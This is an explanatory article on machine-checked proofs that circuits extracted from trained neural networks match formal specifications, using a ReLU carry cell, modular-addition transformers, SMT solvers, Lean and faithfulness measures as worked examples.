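# Machine-checked proofs that a circuit extracted from a trained network equals its specification

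## Trained networks, circuits, specifications and proof assistants

A neural network is a function that multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the totals through simple nonlinear functions, usually over many layers. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The finished network may do its task very well even though its builders don't know how it does it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by looking in the trained weights for an algorithm that a person could have written down.

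A circuit is a part of a trained network, with its weights and connections, that researchers say carries out one task. Most of the evidence for such claims comes from trying the circuit on examples. A proof can provide stronger evidence. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement, made independently of the network, of what output each input should give, and then proves that the circuit agrees with it on every input in a stated domain. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and which checks the proofs mechanically. The proof is about a written-down copy of the circuit, however, and a good part of the difficulty comes from differences between that copy and the network that actually runs.

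### A cell that adds binary digits

Networks commonly use the nonlinear function ReLU(x) = max(0, x) ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies this function. The graph of ReLU is flat for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones, so a network of such units computes a function made of straight pieces joined at kinks. Within each piece, a question about the network is a question about linear arithmetic, which makes ReLU networks well suited to exact proof.

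Binary addition needs very little of this. The cell described here is constructed for illustration: nobody trained it, and its numbers merely look like the sort of thing training leaves behind. Adding two binary numbers by hand goes column by column from the right. Each column holds two digits and a carry from the previous column, each of them 0 or 1, so their sum s is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The new carry should be 1 when s is 2 or 3, and the digit to write down is s minus twice the new carry. Two ReLU units produce the carry exactly:

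$$\text{ideal}(s) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$$

The output starts to climb at s = 1, and at s = 2 the subtracted unit begins to cancel the climb, so the value stays at 1 from there on. Training rarely lands on round numbers, though. Suppose it produced this instead:

$$\text{trained}(s) = 1.03\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(s-0.98) - 1.01\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2.02)$$

| s | ideal carry | trained output | carry as read | sum digit |
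|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0206 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0506 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0908 | 1 | 1 |

The raw outputs match the ideal ones only at s = 0, but the trained cell equals its specification once its real-valued outputs are decoded into discrete answers. The decoding rule counts the carry as 1 when the value exceeds 0.5 and as 0 otherwise. The output closest to this threshold, at s = 1, is still 0.4794 below it.

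Real networks do learn something like this. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on 62 small algorithmic tasks. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and pass a list of numbers (the hidden state) from each step to the next. For the task of adding two bitstrings, they plotted about 10,000 hidden states and saw four tight clusters, which they interpret as two bits, the output digit and the carry. Their software replaces such clusters with lookup tables, searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables, and outputs a Python program. It succeeded on 32 of the 62 tasks. Success throughout meant perfect accuracy on test data (65,536 samples at a time for the networks), which is a demanding standard but does not prove correctness on every input.

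### Cutting a circuit out of a network

To extract a circuit, a researcher first represents the network as a graph, in which nodes are components and edges carry one component's output into another's input. The researcher chooses how detailed the graph should be. For GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, *MechRL* (2026) uses a coarse graph of 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and twelve MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. A finer graph goes down to individual neurons and weights. The researcher then keeps part of the graph, switches off the rest, and compares the behaviour of the remaining part with that of the whole network.

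Switching off a component means choosing a value to replace its output. Zero is the obvious choice, but as Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) point out in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the component may never have produced zero in training, and the remaining components would then receive input unlike anything they were fitted to. Mean ablation instead fixes the output at its average over some dataset. Patching uses the value the component had during a run on a different input; *MechRL* overwrites every edge outside the circuit with values from a run on a deliberately corrupted text.

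*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clean example of the whole procedure. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of error on each task, they attached an on/off switch to every node and trained the switches, penalising both errors and circuit size. They held each switched-off node at its mean activation. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another registers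 which kind, and an attention head copies the kind forward to the place where the string has to close. As a check, they removed only the circuits' nodes from the full network, and performance on the tasks collapsed.

The usual yardstick for a comparison of this kind is a score named faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it, for a circuit C in a model M, as

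$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}[\,m(C,x) - m(\emptyset,x)\,]}{\mathbb{E}_{x}[\,m(M,x) - m(\emptyset,x)\,]}$$

Here m is some numerical measure of the output, the empty set stands for a model with every component ablated, and the expectation is an average over a dataset. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, but an imperfect one can too, because errors on different inputs can cancel in the average. For example, if m is 1 for the full model and 0 for the ablated model on each of two inputs, a circuit for which m is 2 on one input and 0 on the other has a faithfulness of exactly 1, even though it is wrong on both. Averaging the size of the disagreement on each input would prevent this cancellation, but the score would still describe only the inputs in the dataset.

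### Samples and all inputs

Agreement on a few samples can be weak evidence that a circuit matches its model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the extreme case of a single sample, where the circuit and the model may be vastly different functions whose graphs happen to cross at that point. More samples help, and may be enough for ordinary purposes, but they help least with errors that occur only on rare inputs.

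Addition has many rare cases that random testing can miss. There are 2^128 possible pairs of 64-digit binary numbers, about 3.4 × 10^38. A network might add them all correctly except when a carry starts in the lowest column and travels through all the others. This happens only when both lowest digits are 1 and each of the other 63 columns contains exactly one 1, so a random pair triggers the fault with probability 2^−65. At a billion random tests per second, finding the first failure would take over a thousand years on average, though a person who understands carrying would test this case almost immediately.

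Something similar happened with another circuit that Gao and colleagues extracted, which decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. The circuit does well on its task, but the average shrinks as the text gets longer. From this mechanism, the researchers correctly predicted that a long enough nested list would push the signal below the threshold, making the model close one bracket where it needed two. The full network made the same mistake, as did ordinary dense networks of similar ability. The circuit therefore matched the network, and the error came from the method the network had learned, which works for short lists.

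Adversarial search finds bad inputs more effectively than random sampling, but neither can rule out a worse input. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies sparse stand-ins that researchers fit to a language model's layers because the layers themselves are too hard to interpret. If an attack finds an input on which a stand-in and its layer differ by some amount, the worst difference is at least that large. For an upper limit, the paper uses a verifier, a program that bounds the difference over an entire region of inputs. The true worst case lies between the two numbers. In GPT-2, both numbers rise in the later layers. This is informative because a rise in the verifier's bound alone could have meant only that the bound was looser there.

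Running the circuit can still prove that it meets its specification if the runs cover every case. The adding cell has eight possible inputs, which give only four sums, so trying all four covers the whole domain. If the arithmetic is exact, the table above already amounts to a proof by cases. When the domain is infinite or too large to list, the proof needs some other argument.

### Searching for a counterexample

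An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that takes a formula built from logical connectives and arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or reports that none exist. To prove a property, one asks the solver to find a violation. For the adding cell, the query would ask for an s among 0, 1, 2 and 3 such that either s is at most 1 and the trained output exceeds 0.5, or s is at least 2 and the trained output is 0.5 or less. Each ReLU splits into two cases: its input is positive and its output equals the input, or its input is not positive and its output is zero. Within each combination of cases, only linear inequalities remain. The solver works through the combinations and reports that no such s exists, which proves the property if the report is correct.

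The same query has a different result if s can be any real number from 0 to 3. The solver looks for a value of s where the trained and ideal cells give different carries, with each output read at the threshold 0.5. It can now return s = 1.48, where the trained output is 0.515 and the ideal output is 0.48. This difference doesn't affect addition, because no column of binary digits adds up to 1.48, but it shows that "the cell is correct" has no definite meaning until the domain is specified.

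Hadad and colleagues note that questions of this form have exact answers in principle for networks with ReLU units and other piecewise-linear parts, though in practice verifiers often compute safe over-estimates to save time. Their experiments apply both sampling and verification to the same task. A greedy algorithm deletes components from a small image-recognition network one at a time, and keeps a deletion if the remaining circuit still matches the full network to within a tolerance. One version checks the match on sampled inputs, while the other requires a verifier, α,β-CROWN, to confirm it throughout a continuous neighbourhood of those inputs.

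| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the neighbourhood | Average size, sampled / verified | Seconds, sampled / verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

The verified circuits hold in every case because the algorithm rejected any deletion that the verifier could not confirm. They are only slightly larger than circuits found without verification, but finding them takes thousands of times longer. The certificates show that a circuit matches the network it came from, within a tolerance and near particular images. They do not involve a separate specification of the task.

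When a solver reports a violation, a person can check it by plugging in the values, without trusting the solver. This check isn't possible when the solver reports that no violation exists, and a bug in a large, heavily optimised solver could produce the same report. One remedy is a certificate, extra data that a much simpler program can use to confirm the result, and proof assistants are built around this idea.

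### Theorem statements, proof terms and the kernel

Leonardo de Moura started the Lean project at Microsoft Research in 2013 with the aim of joining the automation of tools such as SMT solvers to a small checker that deserves a high level of trust. A user of Lean begins with definitions and a theorem statement. For the adding cell the statement might read as follows, once the user has defined the three functions it mentions:

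```
theorem carry_correct :
  ∀ s : Fin 4, readCarry (trained s) = specCarry s
```

`Fin 4` is the type whose values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the symbol ∀ means "for all". The statement therefore includes its domain, so nobody can omit it by accident.

Lean treats a statement as a type, which, as in programming, describes what kind of value something is, and it treats a proof as a value of that type. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of a statement about all s is also a function, one that takes any s and returns a proof for that s, so a finite piece of text can settle infinitely many cases. People usually write tactics instead of writing these functions out. Tactics are short commands that construct the function step by step, and Lean translates them into one complete object, the proof term. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal,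 2026) explains that a small trusted part of Lean, the kernel, checks the proof term, not the tactics.

According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness, because the kernel rejects any faulty term the tactic builds. Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes the same arrangement, with a type checker as the kernel. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof came from a person, an SMT solver with suitable output or a language model. A false statement fails the check. *Proofs*, a beginner's tutorial on Lean, has the reader claim that 1 + 1 = 3 and ask for a proof by calculation; Lean computes both sides and returns an error because they do not reduce to the same value. For a domain as small as the adding cell's, this kind of calculation can be the entire proof.

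### From the running network to the intended task

A user who wants to rely on a network's addition has to get from one end of this chain to the other:

running network → extracted circuit → formal copy of the circuit → specification → intended task

An equivalence theorem covers only the link between the formal copy and the specification. Once the kernel accepts the proof, that link is about as secure as anything in software. The other links in the chain need other kinds of support.

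A theorem about an extracted circuit may not hold for the running network. If the adding cell came from a larger network, for example, another component might add 0.6 to the carry on a few unusual inputs. The network would then get those sums wrong, even though the theorem about the cell would still be true. Faithfulness scores and the certificates of Hadad and colleagues both concern how the circuit relates to the network.

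The difficulty in making a formal copy of the extracted circuit is translation. In the constructed example, the weight 1.03 is an exact decimal, whereas a computer stores a nearby binary fraction and rounds after almost every operation. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for defining, running and verifying networks inside Lean, uses the term "semantic gap" for the general mismatch between the network that someone executes and the object that someone analyses. It lists several possible sources: floating-point behaviour, array layout, preprocessing and the exact meaning of each operation. *Masked Attention Pooling Is Invariant to Padding and Permutation* (2026) shows one way to narrow the gap. Its theorems concern a Lean definition of a weighted average that should ignore filler entries. To connect the definition with working code in JAX, a numerical library for Python, the project records the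 operations that the code performs at two fixed input sizes, imports the recording into Lean and proves that it agrees with the definition. This proof would fail for code that blanked out the filler entries but still counted them in the total weight. However, the proof starts from the recording, so it does not establish that the recording matches the code. *Type Checking in Lean 4* makes a related distinction for Lean's own programs. The kernel can check a statement about a program without compiling it, but anyone who runs the compiled program has to trust the compiler as well.

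No theorem can cover the last link, from specification to intended task, because the intended task is not a formal object. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. For example, the adding cell's specification has to require both that the sum digit plus twice the carry equal s and that the digit be 0 or 1. The equation alone is a natural specification, but it is too weak, because the cell computes its digit by subtracting twice the carry from s, so the equation holds whatever the carry is. A broken cell that always carried 1 would satisfy it, and for s = 0 would output the digit −2. With both requirements, each s has exactly one answer. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of the weaker statement, because that statement is true, so a reader who knows how addition works has to notice that it is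 the wrong specification.

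## What "the circuit equals the specification" can mean

A proof can fully establish that the formal copy of a circuit equals its specification, but "equals" can mean several things. A circuit returns real numbers, while a specification usually returns something discrete, such as a digit or a word, so two researchers could prove different theorems about the same weights and both say that the circuit equals its specification.

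### Exact equality and decoded equality

Let D be the domain, f the function that the circuit computes and g the specification. Exact equality requires the circuit to output the very numbers that the specification gives:

$$\forall x \in D:\quad f(x) = g(x)$$

Decoded equality adds a decoding rule δ, which turns the circuit's real-valued outputs into one of the specification's answers:

$$\forall x \in D:\quad \delta(f(x)) = g(x)$$

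The adding cell's domain consists of four sums. The cell fails the first test because it outputs 0.0206 instead of 0 at s = 1, but it passes the second because applying a threshold of 0.5 to its output gives the correct carry for every sum.

An error bound, such as |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ 0.0908 for this cell, is between the two definitions in strength. Any bound below 0.5 would imply decoded equality at this threshold.

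### Choosing the domain, the decoding and the candidate answers

The theorem must specify a particular decoding rule. A theorem stating only that some suitable rule exists would establish almost nothing, because one exists for any circuit that never gives the same output for two inputs with different answers. For example, a circuit that returns s unchanged gives the right carry every time if its output is decoded with a threshold of 1.5, but the decoding does all the computation. The natural choice is therefore the rule that the surrounding system applies to the circuit's output, and a theorem that uses a cleverer rule deserves suspicion.

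In the adding cell, any threshold from 0.0206 up to but not including 1.0506 gives the same four carries. A threshold of 1.06 would give the wrong carry at s = 2. If the next column receives the raw value instead of the decoded carry, its sum may be 1.0206, which is outside the theorem's domain.

Restricting the domain makes a theorem easier to prove. If someone defined D as the inputs that the circuit gets right, the theorem would be true of every circuit. A useful domain is one that a person can describe without running the circuit, such as "all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112".

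Many networks give every possible answer a score, called a logit, and the decoding picks the highest. With C as the set of candidate answers and z_c(x) as the score of candidate c, decoded equality becomes

$$\forall x \in D\;\; \forall c \in C,\ c \neq g(x):\quad z_{g(x)}(x) > z_c(x)$$

The strict inequality rules out ties, which would otherwise need a separate rule. Shrinking C weakens the theorem. For example, a circuit may score the correct quotation mark above the wrong one but score an unrelated word above both, and the full network would then print that word. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which applies solvers to transformer circuits, similarly restricts its claims to a "projected task decision" over a declared domain. Restricting the candidates is reasonable as long as the theorem includes the restriction.

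### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The network had memorised those pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data. It did badly on the remaining pairs until around pass 10,000, when its accuracy climbed to near 100%. The researchers then worked out from the weights how the network was adding.

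The network places each number on a circle. It represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and it does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers combine these values into the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. The last layer then gives each candidate answer c a score close to

$$\text{score}_c(a,b) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

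where the α_k are positive weights. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer, and is smaller otherwise.

Decoded equality can be proved without any of this. A program runs the formal copy on every pair in exact arithmetic and compares the right answer's score with the 112 others, which takes 1,430,128 comparisons. If the right answer always wins, decoded equality holds. Because the proof doesn't involve cosines, the same program would work on a network that used other frequencies or none.

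The published figures already come close to such a check. Nanda and colleagues report an average loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the pairs they held out of training. The loss on one pair is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If the network answers a pair wrongly, p is at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. Losses are never negative, and the total over the roughly 8,940 held-out pairs is about 0.002, so the network cannot have got any of them wrong. Its accuracy on the training pairs had reached 100% long before. This is good evidence that decoded equality holds on the whole domain, but a program computed these figures in rounded arithmetic, and nobody derived the result from the weights in a proof assistant.

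A proof through the algorithm takes more work and explains more. Its first half shows that the ideal scores pick the right answer. Suppose the network used a single frequency. Since 113 is prime, the multiples of k leave every possible remainder exactly once, so some wrong answer always sits one step away from the right one on the circle. For k = 1 it is the neighbouring number. For k = 14 it is the answer that is off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112. In either case the right answer wins by only

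$$1 - \cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.0015$$

The second half shows that the network's actual scores are close enough to the ideal ones. If each score can be off by up to ε, the right score could fall by ε while a wrong one rises by ε, so the proof requires 2ε to be less than the gap. With one frequency, ε must be below about 0.0008, and imprecision in the trained weights could easily cause larger errors than that.

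Adding frequencies solves the problem, because a wrong answer that nearly ties at one frequency usually scores low at another. The answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 and −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies had weight 1, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer, off by 16, would score about 2.59. The gap would be 2.41, more than a thousand times larger than at frequency 14 alone.

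McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove a general result of this kind. For addition modulo n with m frequencies drawn at random, the gap exceeds δm with probability at least ρ whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four random frequencies have at least an even chance of a gap above 0.4. The theorem assumes perfect cosines of equal weight. It helps explain why networks learn several frequencies, but it does not prove that a particular trained network adds correctly.

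The second half of the proof is still missing for the trained network. Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the scores, but that figure is an average, and a proof requires a limit on the worst error.

### Hard cases for the definition

A lookup table with 12,769 entries satisfies decoded equality for addition modulo 113, and it should, because someone who only needs correct sums has no reason to care how the circuit produces them. The table is a problem when people treat the theorem as evidence that the network has learned to add in general. At one stage of training, the modulo-113 network was close to a lookup table of its training pairs, and a theorem restricted to those pairs would have been true of it then. This problem doesn't arise on a large enough domain, because no network can store a table of all 2^128 pairs of 64-bit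 numbers.

A specification copied from the circuit is more troublesome. Suppose the specification for the adding cell is "1 if 1.03·ReLU(s − 0.98) − 1.01·ReLU(s − 2.02) exceeds 0.5, otherwise 0". The circuit meets it by definition, and Lean would accept a one-word proof. On the four possible sums, this specification is the same function as "1 if s is at least 2", so the mathematics can't show that it was copied, and a reader has to judge where the text came from. If someone had copied a specification from the bracket-counting circuit of Gao and colleagues, for example, the circuit's failure on long lists would have counted as correct behaviour. An independently written specification can also miss the intended task, but the circuit can fail to meet it.

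Some specifications permit several answers. Take the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" and ask for values of the three variables that make it true. Five of the eight possible assignments do. A circuit that returns one of the five cannot equal the specification, because the specification is no longer a function. The theorem has to use a relation R that holds between an input and each acceptable answer:

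$$\forall x \in D:\quad R(x,\ \delta(f(x)))$$

Two circuits can both satisfy this and disagree on every input that has more than one acceptable answer. A formula that no assignment makes true has no acceptable answer, so either the domain must exclude such formulas or R must allow the answer "none".

The word "verified" can also refer to a weaker claim. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez trained small transformers to add decimal numbers. They called a model "known-good" if people understand its algorithm and circuits and have identified and tested all edge cases, and if it makes at most one error in a million predictions. In a footnote, they explain that "verified" means that a group of neurons contributes to the output in an understandable way, "with supporting empirical evidence".

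An earlier one-layer model reached about 99% accuracy but failed when a carry had to pass through several columns. The new two-layer model classifies each pair of digits as a definite carry if they sum to 10 or more, a possible carry if they sum to 9, and no carry otherwise. It then combines these cases across columns. The researchers found the cases in the activations and tested each component's role by ablation, but they only conjecture that the MLP layers combine the cases.

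Five-digit addition has ten billion possible questions, so an accuracy of 99.9999% allows ten thousand wrong answers. In ten-digit addition, which they also studied, a network could fail every time a carry runs through all ten columns and still meet the accuracy condition, because the chance of such a sum is 0.45 × 10⁻⁹. The list of edge cases is meant to catch this kind of failure, but it includes only the cases its writers thought of, whereas a theorem about all inputs doesn't need a list.

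Quirke and colleagues also copied an adder known to work into a larger network, then trained that network to subtract as well. Most of the copied components ended up serving both operations, and attempts to hold their weights fixed lowered accuracy. A theorem about the original adder's weights would have needed a new proof for the new weights.

### Equal outputs from different algorithms

The adding cell has a simpler rival that uses one ReLU unit:

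$$\text{short}(s) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$$

The one-unit cell outputs 0, 0, 1 and 2 for the four sums, which a threshold of 0.5 decodes to the correct carries, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Its decoded answer matches that of the ideal two-unit cell for every real s, so comparing decoded answers cannot distinguish the two cells on any domain. A theorem about inputs and outputs therefore cannot show that a circuit uses the algorithm researchers attribute to it.

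Trained networks differ in this way too. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found two algorithms. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Networks whose attention was constant used another, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. At a single frequency the scores are

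$$\text{Clock: } \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59}\right) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi k(a-b)}{59}\right)\right| \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59}\right)$$

The extra factor does not depend on c, so both formulas rank the candidates in the same order. But when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre, and the factor can fall to 0.027. This shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so the network can tolerate less error.

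Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms by reducing a constant-attention network to one circle at a time and measuring how well each formula fit its scores. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75%. This network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with a single circle and 91.4% with three, while a Clock network reached 100% with three. So the same theorem of decoded equality could hold for both full networks, but a proof that relies on the algorithm would need different lemmas and error bounds for each.

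Whether these count as two algorithms depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues argue that both carry out one abstract procedure: choose a few frequencies, have each neuron respond to a group of answers close together on its circle, and find the answer the groups have in common. They compare the two to versions of one search algorithm that store their data differently. The mathematical description also affects what an analysis finds. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime had found a dense mixture of frequencies and no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the network in the Fourier basis that suits addition. In the basis that suits multiplication, the pattern is sparse and shows that the network converts multiplication into addition by taking discrete logarithms.

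Equal outputs would reveal the circuit's algorithm if the architecture permitted only one way to compute them. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) takes a step toward establishing such constraints, with Lean-checked theorems about what a one-layer, attention-only transformer can compute on Boolean inputs. It proposes the theorems as a reference point for asking whether the architecture requires a computation observed in a trained toy model or training merely happened to find it. The theorems do not concern any trained weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that, for trained networks, current formal methods certify behaviour but do not supply a unique true circuit.

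None of this matters to anyone who relies only on the outputs inside the domain. People who want to predict what the network does outside the domain, or to reuse one part of the network, need a stronger definition.

### Requiring agreement at every step

One stronger definition also compares intermediate results, and the adding cell meets it. For the four sums, its first hidden unit outputs 0, 0.02, 1.02 and 2.02, and its second outputs 0, 0, 0 and 0.98. Rounded to whole numbers, these equal the ideal cell's values of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 0, 0, 0, 1. The one-unit cell fails because it has no counterpart to the second unit. There are only four inputs, so checking each one is a proof by cases.

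*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into four axioms. It splits the network T and the proposed algorithm H into the same number of steps. A function α_i translates the network's activations after step i into the algorithm's symbols, and γ_i translates symbols back into activations. T_{≤i} means the first i steps of the network, and T_{>i} means the rest. Each equation must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for an input x drawn from a chosen distribution.

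| Axiom | Equation |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(T_{\le i}(x)) = H_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(T_{\le i}(x)) = H_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{\le i-1}(x)))$ |
| Prefix replaceability | $T(x) = T_{>i}(\gamma_i(H_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ |
| Component replaceability | $T(x) = T_{>i}(\gamma_i(H_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{\le i-1}(x)))))$ |

The equivalence axioms test whether the algorithm predicts the network's internal state, either from the start (prefix equivalence) or one step at a time (component equivalence). The replaceability axioms test whether the network still gives the same answer when the algorithm replaces some of its steps. If component equivalence holds for every input, prefix equivalence follows by induction. If ε is nonzero, the errors can add up. For example, if twenty steps each fail on a different 5% of inputs, the whole algorithm can fail on every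 input.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Each formula had ten clauses of two terms and at most five variables. They generated a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas, labelled them with the SMT solver Z3, and trained on 60% of them. The network classified 99.76% of the rest correctly, so decoded equality with the specification "satisfiable or not" is false.

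Their interpretation has three steps. The first block of the network parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 hidden neurons test the formula against various assignments out of the 32 possible. The output layer outputs "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is active. They described the neurons in two ways, with decision trees and with simpler rules by which a neuron is active if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. The table gives the 95% confidence upper limit on ε for the two component axioms.

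| Step | Predicting the internal state | Replacing the step |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | 0.0000374 | 0.0418 |
| Testing assignments, decision trees | 0.182 | 0.0128 |
| Testing assignments, simpler rules | 0.309 | 0.00290 |
| Combining the results | 0.00433 | 0.00433 |

The simpler rules preserve the network's answers better than the decision trees do, but they get the pattern of active neurons wrong on about 31% of formulas. Someone who tested only the outputs would have preferred the worse account of the mechanism. To get the replacement figures, the researchers also had to set active neurons to 2, well above the 0.5 at which they count a neuron as active. Without this, ε rose to 0.249 and 0.135.

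All of these numbers are measurements. The first is what 80,000 test formulas with no mismatches would give, and it limits the error rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. Z3 also checked whether the neuron descriptions can evaluate every formula of this kind correctly, but that check covers the written interpretation, not the weights.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested the 113-hour network. Nanda and colleagues had compared and replaced its individual components but had not tested how errors build up from one step to the next. Palumbo and colleagues obtained an ε of 0.000335, again with no mismatches, but this result depends heavily on α. For the middle step, they counted two internal states as equal if the rest of the computation treats them identically, which brings the test close to a comparison of outputs. When they instead rounded the internal values to one decimal place, ε was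 1, so the equivalence axioms gave no assurance for that step. A translation function, like a decoding rule, can perform too much of the computation itself. The domain has only 12,769 pairs, however, so all of them could be checked, and with a fixed α and exact arithmetic that check would be a proof.

### Changing a variable inside the network

A network may contain a value without using it. *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, 2026) tests whether a value is used by changing it and observing the output. The task is to add 1 to an n-bit binary number, which the adding cell does when the second number is zero and the first carry is 1. The specification has three variables at each position k, counting from the left: the input bit B; the carry C, which is 1 if all lower bits are 1; and the output Y, which is 1 if exactly one of B and C is 1.

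For example, the successor of 0110 is 0111. In the second column from the right, B is 1 and C is 0, so Y is 1. For the input 0111, the carry into that column is 1. If the researchers copy the network's representation of this carry into its run on 0110, Y should change to 0 according to the specification. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the fraction of such swaps after which the network's output matches the specification's, and guessing would give 0.5.

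Because nobody knows in advance where a network stores its carry, the researchers used 2,000 pairs of inputs to search for the single direction in the activations that gives the best score for each variable, then tested it on 1,000 other pairs. They repeated this at every position, in two-layer transformers with about 404,000 weights and for numbers of 8 to 24 bits. The average scores ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. Each variable scored highest at the component where the specification predicted it: B after the first attention layer, C after the first MLP and Y after the second. Directions that merely allowed a simple classifier to read the variable with at least 97% accuracy scored only 0.68 to 0.82 when the researchers swapped them, so the test detects something that reading values out of the activations misses.

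In the controls, an untrained network scored about 0.5, as expected. When the researchers changed the rule for Y from "exactly one of B and C" to "both B and C" or "either B or C", the score for Y fell to 0.52 and 0.54, but the scores for B and C stayed at 0.98 and 0.96. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, which compares the network's output with the output of the altered specification. "Exactly one" and "both" give the same output only when B and C are both 0, so the scores for B and C should have fallen too, unless the researchers scored those variables in some other way.

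Lu and colleagues call the specification "verified" when every variable's intervention score is above 0.95. At a threshold of 0.90 every case passes, and at 0.99 only one does, the input bit in 8-bit numbers. Their evidence about outputs is closer to a proof. For numbers of up to 16 bits, the training and test sets together contain every input, and the reported accuracy on both is 1.00, so unless that figure was rounded up, the output is correct for every input. Running more pairs cannot turn the intervention scores into a proof, because any score below 1 means that some swaps have already produced the wrong output.

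## Whether the extracted circuit is the network's own computation

A theorem about an extracted circuit can be true while the full network gets sums wrong, because the theorem leaves out what the removed parts contribute. The network can also get every sum right while hardly depending on the circuit, if other parts of it compute the answer.

The link between circuit and network needs its own definition. Let f_G be the function that the full network computes, f_C the circuit's function, and a the values that replace the outputs of the removed components. The circuit is faithful over a domain D if

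$$\forall x \in D:\quad \delta(f_C(x \mid a)) = \delta(f_G(x))$$

where δ is the decoding rule. The usual faithfulness score is an average over a dataset, whereas this condition must hold for every input. If it does, and the circuit also meets its specification over D with the same replacement values, then the full network meets the specification over D too. The catch is that the implication also runs the other way. Once someone has proved that the circuit meets the specification, proving that it is faithful over D amounts to proving that the whole network meets the specification over D, and people extract circuits partly to avoid that larger proof.

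Even a faithful circuit may not be the one the network relies on. Suppose a network contains two copies of the adding cell and passes on the larger of their outputs. Each copy is faithful when the other is replaced with zero, but removing either one leaves every carry unchanged.

### What replaces the removed parts

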